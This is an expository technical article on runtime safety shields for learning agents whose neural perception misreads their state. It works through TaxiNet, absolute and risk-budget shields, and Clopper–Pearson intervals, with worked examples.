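# Runtime Shields for Agents with Imperfect Perception: Interval POMDPs and Conformal Prediction

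## What does a runtime shield do, and why does misperception defeat it?

A runtime shield is software that sits between an agent's controller, which picks each action, and the actuators, which carry it out. The shield checks each action and lets through only those it classifies as safe enough. Researchers developed shields largely for reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a reward and, over many episodes, learns a rule of behaviour that earns as much reward as possible (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). This training doesn't guarantee safety, because the agent has to try actions to learn what they do, and penalising bad outcomes does not rule them out. A shield provides the guarantee separately and leaves the learned controller unchanged. Engineers compute the shield from a formal statement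 of what must never happen and a model of the environment.

The idea came from work on reactive systems, programs that run continuously and respond to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied it to learning agents. The basic construction assumes that the shield receives the true state of the world, but an agent that sees through a camera and a neural network can supply only an estimate. When the network misclassifies what is in front of the agent, the shield checks the action against the wrong state. Two recent remedies make the shield more cautious. Interval POMDPs put lower and upper bounds on how often perception makes each kind of error, and conformal prediction returns a set of possible states instead of a single estimate.

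### One cycle of the agent

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) divides an agent's work into sensing, perceiving, choosing and executing. A shield adds a check before execution. For an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, one cycle runs as follows.

1. Sense: a camera takes a picture of the taxiway.
2. Perceive: a neural network turns the picture into a short description of the aircraft's position, such as "left of centre". This output is the reading; most papers call it an observation.
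3. Choose: the controller picks a steering command, either from the latest reading or from a longer record. Scarbro and Mangal's controller takes in the last ten pairs of readings and actions.
4. Check: the shield compares the command with the actions it allows in the present situation.
5. Execute: the actuators carry out the command, the aircraft moves, and the cycle starts again.

The standard model of how such a system moves is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a list of states, a list of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. Könighofer and colleagues use the example of a delivery drone on a grid of cells, with a wind from the southwest. If the drone is in cell 4A and flies north, it reaches cell 4B with probability p, and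 with probability 1−p the wind carries it into cell 5B, where there is a building. The designer marks 5B and every other collision cell as unsafe in advance. The remaining cells are called safe, which means only that nothing has gone wrong yet. A controller is a rule for picking an action.

Given an MDP and a list of unsafe states, engineers can compute a table of the actions allowed in each true state. This table, which Scarbro and Mangal write as Ω, is the perfect-perception shield. There are several ways to compute it, but at runtime the system only needs to look up the allowed actions for the current state in the finished table.

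### A menu or a correction

Alshiekh and colleagues described two places where a shield can act: before the controller or after it. In preemptive shielding, the shield gives the controller a set of safe actions to choose from. In post-posed shielding, the controller can propose any action, and the shield passes it on unchanged if it is safe or replaces it with a safe action if it is not.

A menu leaves the final decision to the controller, which can pick the best of the permitted actions for its task. But the learning algorithm must be able to accept a list of forbidden actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that popular algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, have versions that can, and that a menu can be hard to add to an algorithm without one. Overwriting is easier to add, because it works with a controller that is already trained and needs no information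 about the shield. When the shield overwrites an action during learning, however, the environment responds to the shield's action, and a careless set-up credits the reward to the one the controller proposed. Frequent overwriting can also slow exploration. As one mitigation, Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the controller submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

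In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), controllers that had a shield throughout training performed better than controllers that received one only afterwards, on tasks that included cruise control and running an oil pump. The paper's explanation is that a controller trained without a shield may learn a strategy that conflicts with it, so the shield's later corrections disrupt the controller's behaviour more.

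The two forms are closely related. As *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) points out, an overwriting shield needs only the menu. It keeps the proposed action if the menu includes it and otherwise substitutes one that is on the menu. Scarbro and Mangal define their shield as a menu, but in their experiments the controller can propose any action, and the system replaces it with a random action from the menu if it is not on the menu. In either form, an empty menu leaves the agent with no permitted action, so a real system needs a fallback, such as braking or calling a human operator.

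### When the state is hidden

An agent with a camera never observes its state directly, only readings that depend on it. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this by extending an MDP with a set of possible readings and the probability Z(o|s) that perception outputs reading o when the true state is s. Scarbro and Mangal call Z(o|s) an emission probability. It combines the effects of the camera, weather, lighting and network into one number for each pair of state and reading.

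Since the state is hidden, the agent can at most assign a probability to each state, given its past actions and readings. This distribution is called the belief. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) draw the state estimator and the shield as separate components of the loop. Even if every row of the table Ω is correct, a wrong estimate will make the shield use the wrong row. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this in their list of drawbacks, noting that a shield can keep the system out of a state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

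### TaxiNet

The standard test case for this problem is TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. The network uses a single camera image to estimate the cross-track error (the distance from the centreline in metres) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline). A conventional controller turns these estimates into a steering command.

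In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues ran TaxiNet more than 4,000 times in a flight simulator, with random weather, time of day and starting position. The aircraft had ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline and then had to stay there. It managed this in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When the team replayed the failures they had found, giving the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, none of them recurred, so the fault lay in perception rather than in the steering logic. The causes included dim morning light, the aircraft's own shadow in the afternoon and an intersection where another runway obscured the markings. Retraining on more varied images cut runway departures to 0.6%, although the network still handled the intersection badly. *Scenario-based Compositional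 Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) also accounts for light, splitting Boeing's images into bright and dark sets and building a separate error model for each.

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues sorted TaxiNet's outputs into classes so that they could analyse the system mathematically. They used five classes for distance (far left, left, centre, right, far right) and three for heading (pointing left, straight, pointing right). They defined failure as being more than 8 metres from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off its direction. On 11,108 images, the network got the distance class right 62% of the time and the heading class 70%. It got the distance class right in 84% of images with the aircraft on the centreline, but in only 36% at the far right and 25% at the far left, where a wrong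 steering command does the most damage. Păsăreanu and colleagues attributed the higher accuracy at the centre to training data in which the aircraft mostly followed the centreline.

Their published model lets us trace one such error to its outcome. Suppose the aircraft is at the far right and pointing right. If the network reads this correctly, the controller turns left and the aircraft straightens up. But the network classifies far-right images as "centre" with probability 0.24, and right-pointing images as "straight" with probability 0.377. The model treats the two errors as independent, so they occur together about 9% of the time. When they do, the controller receives "centre, straight" and keeps going straight, and the aircraft rolls off the taxiway. A shield that used the same reading would not intervene, because going straight is safe for an aircraft that is centred and straight.

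Misreading the heading as "pointing left", which happens with probability 0.107 for right-pointing images, is just as bad. From the far-right position it causes a failure whatever distance class the network reports, because the controller either goes straight and leaves the taxiway or turns further right and exceeds the heading limit. Adding these cases brings the chance of failure on the next move to about 20%, and in every case the command is safe for the position the network reported.

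Later shielding studies kept the task and its coarse grid. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) recreated the task with a small wheeled robot on a simulated taxiway. It used the same 15 combinations of distance and heading, and the robot could go straight, left or right. The baseline was a shield computed for perfect perception and applied to the network's single best estimate. Scarbro and Mangal's version of TaxiNet adds a failure state, for a total of 16.

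### A robot with three positions

Suppose a taxiing robot is always in one of three positions: L (the left edge), C (the centre) or R (the right edge). It can steer left, go straight or steer right, and its perception network outputs a reading of l, c or r. Before deployment, engineers tested the network on 100 labelled images from each position.

| True position | Allowed actions, Ω | Reading l | Reading c | Reading r |
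|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | steer right | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| C | steer left, straight, steer right | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| R | steer left | 1 | 9 | 90 |

This network is right nine times in ten, which is better than TaxiNet, but it is worse in that it occasionally mistakes one edge for the other. Păsăreanu and colleagues found no case in which TaxiNet classed a far-left image as far right, or the reverse, though it did confuse left and right in a handful of milder cases.

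For the moment, take the counts as exact probabilities, so that Z(l|R), the probability of reading l at the right edge, is 0.01. (A hundred images cannot settle so small a rate, which is why interval POMDPs work with bounds.) A belief update then has two steps. The agent first shifts its old belief according to the action it has just taken, using the MDP's probabilities. It then multiplies the belief in each state by the emission probability of the new reading and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This second step is Bayes' rule:

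new belief in s = Z(o|s) × belief in s ÷ (sum of the same product over all states)

Suppose that after its last move the robot's belief gives each position a probability of one third, and the robot then receives the reading l. The products are 0.90 × 1/3 = 0.3000 for L, 0.05 × 1/3 = 0.0167 for C and 0.01 × 1/3 = 0.0033 for R. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.32, gives a new belief of 93.8% for L, 5.2% for C and 1.0% for R.

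The starting belief strongly affects the result. If earlier readings had put the robot at R with probability 90% and at C with 10%, the same reading l would leave R at 64% and C at 36%, so the right edge would still be the more likely position even though the network's output was the left edge.

A shield that treats each reading as correct does none of this. It only looks up Ω for the reported position, so the effect of a misreading depends on where the robot really is. At C the errors are harmless, since the shield allows only "steer right" after l and only "steer left" after r, and both are safe at the centre. At R, the reading c came up 9 times in 100. After that reading, the shield allows all three actions although only "steer left" is safe, so the robot's safety depends on which action the controller proposes.

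The reading l at R came up once in 100. When it does, the shield looks up Ω(L), which permits only "steer right", and that action takes the robot off the taxiway. If the shield works as a menu, the controller has nothing else to pick. If it works by overwriting, it replaces the controller's command with "steer right", even when the controller has kept track of earlier readings and correctly proposes "steer left".

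## What can a shield guarantee when perception is perfect?

Interval shields and conformal shields both start from the perfect-perception table Ω. Even when the agent always knows its true state, the guarantee from Ω depends on whether the designer requires zero risk or accepts a small risk.

### Zero risk

A classical shield rules out every path to an unsafe state. Alshiekh and colleagues computed theirs by treating the agent's operation as a game against its environment. In each round, the environment makes a move, such as a gust of wind, and the agent responds with an action. The agent loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing whatever the environment does, and the shield allows only actions that keep the agent inside it.

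The standard way to find the winning region is to work backwards. The algorithm starts with a list of the unsafe states and adds every state in which each available action could lead to a state already on the list. It repeats this until the list stops growing, and the states not on the list are the winning region.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the need to plan ahead with a car heading for a cliff. For example, suppose the car moves three cells per step and falls when its distance to the edge reaches zero. At each step it can hold its speed or brake, and braking reduces its speed by one cell per step before it moves. Stopping from full speed takes 2 + 1 = 3 cells, so a car at full speed with three cells left cannot avoid falling. A car at full speed six cells away will be in that position after one step if it doesn't brake. The shield therefore makes the car brake at six cells, but allows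 either action at seven.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two desirable guarantees. A shield is safe if every controller becomes safe once the shield corrects it. It is permissive if it never changes the actions of a controller that was already safe. When the limit on risk is zero, the classical shield has both properties. It is safe because an allowed action leads only to states where another zero-risk action exists, so the agent can continue safely forever. It is permissive because a blocked action has some chance of leading to a state from which no controller can rule out failure, so no zero-risk controller would take it.

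*Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding* (Könighofer, 2026) identifies an accurate model of the world as shielding's central assumption. A classical shield needs a less detailed model than the shields described below, because its model must specify only which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are.

That is also its weakness, because it treats a one-in-a-million gust like a certainty. In the taxiing model that Scarbro and colleagues published for their simulated robot, a steering command takes effect with probability 0.9, and each of the other two commands happens instead with probability 0.05. A robot that is already pointing left fails if it turns further left. Two slips in a row are therefore enough for failure from any position, so the winning region is empty. Over an unlimited run, the robot fails with probability 1, whichever controller steers it. A useful shield for such a system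 has to accept some risk and measure it over a limited number of steps.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

In 2020 Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues proposed a probabilistic shield that judges an action against the safest alternative in the same state. As Heck and colleagues formulate it, V(s) is the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state that any controller can achieve from state s, and Q(s, a) is the lowest probability it can achieve after first taking action a. The designer picks a factor δ between 0 and 1, and the shield allows a if

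δ × Q(s, a) ≤ V(s)

With δ = 0.5, for example, an action may carry up to twice the minimum risk. This relative rule always allows at least one action, because the safest action carries exactly the minimum risk.

But it does not limit the risk of a whole run. Heck and colleagues give an example with three stages. At each of the first two, the agent can either proceed without risk or take an action that fails with probability 0.1. The last stage fails with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does, so the lowest possible total risk is 0.1. One risky action raises the total to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which is less than double the minimum, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows it. At the next stage, the comparison starts again from a minimum of 0.1, and the shield allows the second risky action too. This raises the total to 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. To keep the total below 0.2, the shield could have allowed only one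 of the two risky actions.

Another objection, from Scarbro and colleagues, is that the safest action in a state may itself be very dangerous. A relative shield allows the best available action even if it fails nine times in ten. But where some controller can achieve zero risk, V(s) is 0, so the shield blocks every action with any risk and becomes the classical shield. An additive version, which permits a fixed amount of risk above the minimum, avoids this, but risk still accumulates.

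### A fixed limit for every action

The absolute shield of Scarbro and colleagues drops the comparison. For each state s and action a they compute

σ(s, a) = the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within n further steps after taking a in s

where "lowest" means that the agent behaves as safely as possible after a. The shield allows a if σ(s, a) ≤ r, with the same limit r in every state. The team used PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic models, to calculate σ for every pair of state and action.

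The taxiing model is small enough to work out a few of these values by hand. The table gives the risk of each command in two positions on the left of the taxiway, first over one move and then over two.

| True state | Command | Risk over one move | Risk over two moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of centre, pointing left | turn right | 0.05 | 0.055 |
| Left of centre, pointing left | go straight | 0.05 | 0.14 |
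| Left of centre, pointing left | turn left | 0.90 | 0.905 |
| Far left, pointing left | turn right | 0.10 | 0.145 |
| Far left, pointing left | go straight | 0.95 | 0.953 |
| Far left, pointing left | turn left | 0.95 | 0.953 |

When the risk limit r is 0.1 and the calculation covers one move, the shield allows the robot to go straight from left of centre. With probability 0.9, this takes the robot to the far left, still pointing left, where even the best command fails with probability 0.1. A two-move calculation includes that later risk, so the risk of going straight rises to 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.14, and the shield permits only the right turn. However, looking two moves ahead also raises the risk of the best command at the far left to 0.145, so a robot that gets there has no allowed action.

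### From one action to a whole run

Scarbro and colleagues proved that, under two assumptions, a controller that always obeys an absolute shield reaches an unsafe state within n′ steps with probability at most

1 − (1 − r)^n′

The proof follows the probability that the agent is still safe from one step to the next.

1. Change the model so that an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there. This does not alter the chance of failure, but the chance of having failed by some step now equals the chance of being in an unsafe state at that step.
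2. Consider an agent that is safe and takes an allowed action. The value σ includes the chance that the very next state is unsafe, so this chance is at most r.
3. If the next state is not unsafe, assume that it again has at least one allowed action. Then the same reasoning applies to the next step.
4. Each step therefore preserves at least a fraction 1 − r of the remaining probability of safety. Starting from 1, at least (1 − r)^n′ is left after n′ steps.

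A limit that looks strict for a single action can still allow a high risk of failure over a whole run. With r = 0.1 and 30 steps, the bound on the probability of failure is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 95.8%. With r = 0.001 it is 3.0%. Keeping the bound below 5% over 30 steps requires an r of about 0.0017. In their taxiing tests, Scarbro and colleagues set r at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and ran the robot for up to 30 steps. Shields with these limits remove dangerous actions, but the theorem would offer almost no assurance about them even if perception were perfect.

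The bound does not depend on the lookahead n, which Scarbro and colleagues call somewhat counterintuitive. They explain why with a system that has one safe state and one unsafe state. An action in the safe state leads to the unsafe one with probability r, and otherwise the agent stays where it is and could remain safe from then on. Since σ assumes the best behaviour after the action, it equals r for any lookahead, and the shield allows the action. But the controller may pick the risky action every time, in which case it survives n′ steps with probability exactly (1 − r)^n′. So no better bound can hold for all systems, however far the shield looks ahead. For a particular system, a longer lookahead can still help, as it did when it stopped the robot from going straight.

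### When the shield allows nothing

The theorem's two assumptions are that the shield allows at least one action in the start state and that an agent under the shield never reaches a stuck state. Scarbro and colleagues use this term for a state that is not yet unsafe but where the shield allows no action. The proof fails in a stuck state because the shield no longer restricts the agent, which could then take the worst available action.

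A shield can lead an agent into a state where it allows no action. Suppose the risk limit r is 0.1 and every action in some state X carries a risk of 0.101. An action elsewhere leads to X with probability 0.99 and to a harmless state otherwise. Its risk is 0.99 × 0.101, just under 0.1, so the shield allows it, and an agent that takes it gets stuck with probability 0.99. Scarbro and colleagues built a family of examples in which this probability comes arbitrarily close to 1. There is therefore no general bound below 1 on the probability of getting stuck, and engineers have to check each system separately.

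Changing the lookahead or r can remove the problem, and either change is enough in Scarbro and colleagues' examples. The direction of the change matters, because a longer lookahead can only raise σ. This may block the action that leads into a trap, but it may also leave no allowed action in a state that previously had one, as happened at the far left of the taxiway.

Scarbro and colleagues list several fallbacks for an empty menu:

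- halt the agent
- take another reading
- continue straight ahead
- raise an alarm or hand control to a human operator

Their theorem covers none of these fallbacks, so the designer has to show separately that the chosen one is safe. Halting may suit a slow vehicle on a taxiway, but a drone in flight can't simply stop. Taking another reading helps only if uncertain perception left the agent with no allowed actions, because an agent that already knows its state learns nothing from it. Scarbro and colleagues also suggest using stuck states as an early warning that autonomous control has become risky, and measuring before deployment how often they occur. The tests with imperfect perception included this measurement, and the rates could be high.

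### Staying inside a chosen set

Scarbro and Mangal build their table from a probabilistically controlled invariant set. This is a set of states C from which some controller can keep the system inside C for N steps with probability at least ε. The finite version fixes N, while the infinite version requires the system to stay in C for all future time. *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (2019) defined both and gave algorithms for finding them. Once engineers have such a set, the rule for the table looks only one step ahead:

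allow a in s if the probability that the next state lies in C is at least γ

The set replaces the lookahead, so the shield only has to calculate one step ahead. In the taxiing model, C could contain all of the 15 positions except the two worst, far left pointing left and far right pointing right. When the robot is left of centre and pointing left, turning right keeps it in C with probability 0.90, but going straight does so with probability only 0.05, so a shield with γ = 0.9 blocks going straight.

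This construction also prevents stuck states inside C. If a controller can stay in C for N steps with probability ε, it must stay there for the first step with at least that probability. So every state in C has an action that passes the test, as long as γ is no larger than ε. Checking each of the 13 taxiing positions confirms that some command reaches 0.9. By the same step-by-step argument as before, an agent that starts in C and obeys the shield stays there for H steps with probability at least γ^H. The interval shield's bound, (βγ)^H, adds a factor of β for perception. The guarantee ends once the agent leaves C, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

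The choice of γ can't make up for poor dynamics. With γ = 0.9, the guarantee over 30 steps is only 4.2%. In this model, when the robot is left of centre and pointing left, its best command reaches exactly 0.90, so a higher γ would leave it with no allowed command. Scarbro and Mangal's method for handling perception accepts a table of allowed actions from any source, so it does not depend on this construction.

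### Why a limit on total risk forces a choice

A limit on each action controls the risk of a whole run only indirectly. A designer might prefer to limit the total risk directly, for example to "at most a 50% chance of ever crashing", with a shield that enforces the limit and doesn't interfere with safe controllers. Heck and colleagues proved that no such shield exists in general, using a counterexample with five states.

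In a version of it with rooms, a coin toss sends a robot to room A or room B. In each room one action is safe and the other crashes the robot for certain. The limit on the total risk is 0.5. Consider three controllers:

| Controller | In room A | In room B | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crash | safe | 0.5 |
| 2 | safe | crash | 0.5 |
| 3 | crash | crash | 1 |

Controllers 1 and 2 respect the limit, so a permissive shield has to leave them unchanged. It must therefore allow controller 1 to crash in room A and controller 2 to crash in room B. But a shield that allows both crashes also leaves controller 3 unchanged. In room A, the shield cannot distinguish controller 1 from controller 3, because they differ only in what they would have done in room B. Heck and colleagues extended the result to every limit strictly between 0 and 1 by adding another random step at the start.

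Total risk depends on all the branches a run could take, but a shield observes only one. This doesn't matter at a limit of zero, because a zero-risk controller has to be safe on each branch separately. The absolute shield avoids this problem by being strict everywhere. To keep the risk below 0.5 over the two steps of this example, it needs r of about 0.29. With that limit, it blocks the crash in both rooms and interferes with controllers 1 and 2.

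### Spending a risk budget

Heck and colleagues then designed shields that give up as little as possible. Unlike the table Ω, these shields use the agent's whole history.

The *optimistic* shield adds up the extra risk the agent has taken compared with the safest behaviour, weighting each choice by the probability of reaching the point where the agent made it. It assumes the safest possible behaviour on branches the run did not take. The budget for extra risk is the total limit minus the lowest achievable risk, and once a choice would exceed it, the shield permits only the safest actions. The shield never interferes with a safe controller, but it can let an unsafe one pass. In the two-room example, a crash in either room adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is exactly the budget, so the shield allows both.

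The *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst behaviour on the other branches. It blocks risky choices until the agent has behaved safely enough along its own path for the limit to hold under that assumption. This makes every controller safe, but the drawback is that it blocks both crashes in the example.

The two shields can disagree about the same choice. In the three-stage example with a limit of 0.2, suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at the first stage to decide whether to take the risky action. This adds a risk of 0.045, which is within the optimistic shield's budget of 0.1, so that shield allows it. The pessimistic shield starts from the worst total, 0.271, and requires the agent to have gained at least 0.071 in safety. The coin toss gains only 0.0405, so the pessimistic shield blocks it.

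A *saturated* shield lies between them. It is safe, but would become unsafe if it left even one more controller unchanged. In the two-room example, a shield that allows the crash only in room A is saturated, and so is one that allows it only in room B. There are also mixtures, which allow a crash with probability up to p in room A and up to 1 − p in room B. None of these is more permissive than the others overall, so the designer has to choose which controllers matter.

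Heck and colleagues proved that a saturated shield always exists but found no algorithm that computes one directly, so they approach it step by step. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a record of what the agent wanted to do in each situation and add each choice that would keep the worst-case total within the limit. The order matters because adding an unimportant choice early can leave too little room under the limit for a useful one later.

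This can run offline, on a log collected in advance, or online, with an update after each episode. It must not run after every step. If it did, the shield would permit a robot in room A to crash because it does not yet permit a crash in room B, and it would permit a robot that landed in room B to crash for the same reason.

### What the budget buys in tests

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a small grid with slippery cells, two drone-delivery grids and a battery management model. They used a greedy agent that ignores safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acts at random. In every model, some controller can avoid failure entirely. The table shows results for the greedy drone with total risk limited to 20%.

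| Shield | Small grid: risk | Small grid: actions allowed | Large grid: risk | Large grid: actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Relative (additive) | 24.0% | about 100% | 13.9% | 91.5% |
| Optimistic | 24.2% | about 100% | 58.6% | 96.7% |
| Built online | 16.0% | 53.8% | 19.7% | 73.3% |
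| Built offline | 20.0% | 65.6% | 20.0% | 74.3% |

On these grids, the shields built from the agent's behaviour stayed within the risk limit and allowed between 2.6 and 4.6 times as many actions as the classical shield. The pessimistic shield was no more useful than the classical one, despite its more elaborate calculations. The additive relative shield did best on the large grid, where it stayed within the limit and allowed 91.5% of actions, but this was luck. In the battery model with the greedy agent, it blocked almost nothing and left the risk at 47.9%, whether the limit was 1%, 5% or 20%.

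The figures for the optimistic and online shields come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, so they probably understate the risk of longer runs. In the battery model, the optimistic shield also blocked almost nothing, yet the greedy agent's simulated risk was about 16%, compared with the 47.9% that Heck and colleagues calculated for the same agent without a shield.

The extra work at runtime was modest. In the main comparison, the online shield handled at least 700 decisions per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical shield. No shield needed more than 500 megabytes of additional memory. The offline shields learned from a million recorded steps, but most came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000.

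Heck and colleagues also built shields that decide from the current state alone, as the table Ω does. For the greedy drone on the large grid, such a shield allowed only 16.0% of actions, no more than the classical one. Elsewhere it had an advantage because a decision about one state applies to every history that leads there, so the shield needs less data. With the random agent in the battery model and a risk limit of 5%, it kept the risk at 3.7% and allowed 98.9% of actions, compared with 84.1% for the offline shield that used the full history.

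## How are misclassified readings turned into a probability model?

A shield needs the emission probabilities Z(o|s) to apply the table Ω to an agent that receives only readings. Engineers measure these probabilities because they can't calculate them from first principles. That would require a model of everything that affects a camera image, from low sun to wet tarmac, and an analysis of a very large network.

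### From images to a table

Păsăreanu and colleagues treated the camera, the scene and TaxiNet as a single random device that takes in a true position and puts out a position class. The network always gives the same output for the same image, but one position can produce many different images, so its output for a position is random. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect test images with known true states, covering every state.
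2. Run the network on them and count how often it gives each output for each true state. This grid of counts is called a confusion matrix, and developers routinely compute one when they test a classifier.
3. Divide each count by the total for its true state.

For example, of 1,972 images in which the aircraft pointed right, TaxiNet classed 1,017 as pointing right, 744 as straight and 211 as pointing left. Dividing each count by 1,972 gives emission probabilities of 0.516, 0.377 and 0.107. The last two are the error rates behind the taxiing failure described earlier.

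The size of the table depends on the number of states and readings, not on the size of the network, so the analysis takes little computation. Păsăreanu and colleagues combined their table with models of the controller and the aircraft, and a 30-step safety calculation took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. Scarbro and colleagues later used the same construction for a network that outputs sets of positions, with a probability for each set.

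### One error in a hundred images

In the three-position example, the value of 0.01 for Z(l|R) comes from a single misreading in 100 images. If the true rate were 5%, a test of 100 images would still contain at most one such error 3.7% of the time. If it were 0.1%, the test would contain at least one 9.5% of the time. The test therefore can't firmly rule out either rate, even though they differ by a factor of fifty.

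Zeros in the table are more troublesome. TaxiNet placed none of its 398 far-left images on the right side of the taxiway, so those entries are 0. Under Bayes' rule, a single "far right" reading would then make the agent exclude the far left, whatever earlier readings had suggested. But even if the true rate of such errors were 0.5%, a set of 398 images would contain none 14% of the time.

Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the probability of failure because their estimates could be wrong. But the calculation ignored transitions that never appeared in the data, even though their true probability may not be zero. It also failed to finish within two hours for runs longer than four steps.

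### Bounds instead of single numbers

An interval POMDP replaces each entry with a lower bound Z⁻(o|s) and an upper bound Z⁺(o|s). Scarbro and Mangal calculate these with the Clopper–Pearson method, which dates from 1934. It keeps every rate that could plausibly have produced the observed count. Suppose that k out of n images of state s gave the reading o, and let q be a small probability. The lower bound is the rate at which k or more occurrences would have probability q, and the upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer would have probability q. In formulas:

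Z⁻(o|s) = BetaInv(q; k, n − k + 1)

Z⁺(o|s) = BetaInv(1 − q; k + 1, n − k)

BetaInv(q; a, b) is the value that a random number from a Beta(a, b) distribution falls below with probability q, and standard statistics software can compute it. The lower bound is 0 if k is 0, and the upper bound is 1 if k equals n.

A Clopper–Pearson interval misses the true rate with probability at most 2q, whatever the rate and sample size. The Wilson interval, a common and usually narrower alternative, does not guarantee this. For one occurrence in 100 images, a 95% Wilson interval starts at 0.18%. If the true rate is 0.17%, the interval therefore contains it only when the 100 images include no occurrences, which happens 84% of the time rather than 95%. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains that rate 98.7% of the time. Wider intervals make the shield block more actions, but Scarbro and Mangal accept them because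 their safety theorem depends on the coverage guarantee.

### Covering the whole table

The theorem also requires all the intervals to be correct simultaneously. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, a rule called the union bound. If each of nine intervals has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could therefore be as high as 45%. To achieve confidence λ in the whole table, the designer divides the permitted failure probability 1 − λ among the entries.

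With λ = 0.95 and nine entries, each interval may miss with probability 0.05/9 = 0.0056, which makes q = 0.0028. For the single reading of l at the right edge, the upper bound is then the rate p that solves

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹ = 0.0028

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing at most one such reading in 100 images, and the solution is p = 0.078. The same procedure gives the other bounds:

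| True position | Reading l | Reading c | Reading r |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.789–0.965 | 0.029–0.198 | 0.00003–0.078 |
| C | 0.010–0.143 | 0.789–0.965 | 0.010–0.143 |
| R | 0.00003–0.078 | 0.029–0.198 | 0.789–0.965 |

If engineers repeated the whole test many times with fresh images, at least 95% of the resulting tables would contain all nine true rates.

The rates in each row must still add up to 1, which rules out some combinations. At R, for instance, l and c can't both be at their upper bounds, because r would then be 0.724, which is below its lower bound.

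The robot can conclude less from a reading when the model uses intervals instead of single estimates. With the single estimates, the reading l is 90 times as likely at the left edge as at the right, but with the least favourable rates in the intervals, it is only about ten times as likely (0.789 against 0.078).

The union bound is conservative because it holds however the intervals' errors depend on each other. Scarbro and Mangal point out that assuming independent errors would allow narrower intervals, but here they would barely narrow, since each interval's permitted miss probability would rise only from 0.556% to 0.568%. They also suggest methods that treat a whole row jointly, since its counts come from the same images.

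Larger tables need wider intervals, but the width grows gradually. Scarbro and Mangal's TaxiNet model has 16 states and 16 readings, which makes 256 entries. Dividing the same 5% among them would raise the upper bound for one occurrence in 100 images from 7.8% to 11.2%. Their experiments use Clopper–Pearson intervals at a significance level of 0.05. If that level applied to each entry rather than to the whole table, the 256 miss probabilities would add up to far more than 1, and the union bound would give no guarantee for the table as a whole.

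More images narrow the intervals. The next table keeps the observed rate at 1% and the confidence for all nine entries at 95%.

| Images per position | Occurrences | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.003%–7.8% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.34%–2.2% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.75%–1.3% |

Once the counts are large, halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many images. The images must also be spread over all the states, including dangerous ones that a competent controller rarely visits. TaxiNet's test data had 4,084 images from the centreline but only 398 from the far left.

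### Differences within a state

Scarbro and Mangal model uncertainty only in perception. They assume that the system has a finite list of states and that the probabilities of moving between them are known exactly. A real aircraft's position is continuous, so "far left" covers a range of distances, and the network may be more accurate at one end than at the other. The table holds only an average over the positions in the test images.

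In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) modelled the perception of a car that brakes automatically when it detects an obstacle. They divided the distance to the obstacle into bins and computed a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate in each bin, with a union bound over the bins. They then fitted a logistic regression of detection against distance and widened each interval at both ends by the amount the fitted curve changes within the bin. Smaller bins need less widening, but they contain fewer images, so their confidence intervals are wider to begin with.

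They tested this in the driving simulator CARLA with the object detector YOLO11. The car crashed in 330 of 500 runs, so its true probability of staying safe was about 34%. The range of safety probabilities calculated from the widened intervals contained this value for every bin size. Without the widening, the range contained it only for small bins. A model built from single estimates instead of intervals never contained the true value.

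The proof requires that the fitted curve not understate how much the true detection rate changes within a bin. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this largely held in their tests, but leave theoretical analysis of this condition to future work. A logistic curve could miss a sudden drop, such as one caused by a reflection at a particular distance.

### Errors that last for several frames

A POMDP also assumes that each reading is independent of earlier ones, given the true state. Fog, glare or a dirty lens can break this assumption, because whatever spoils one image is likely to spoil the next.

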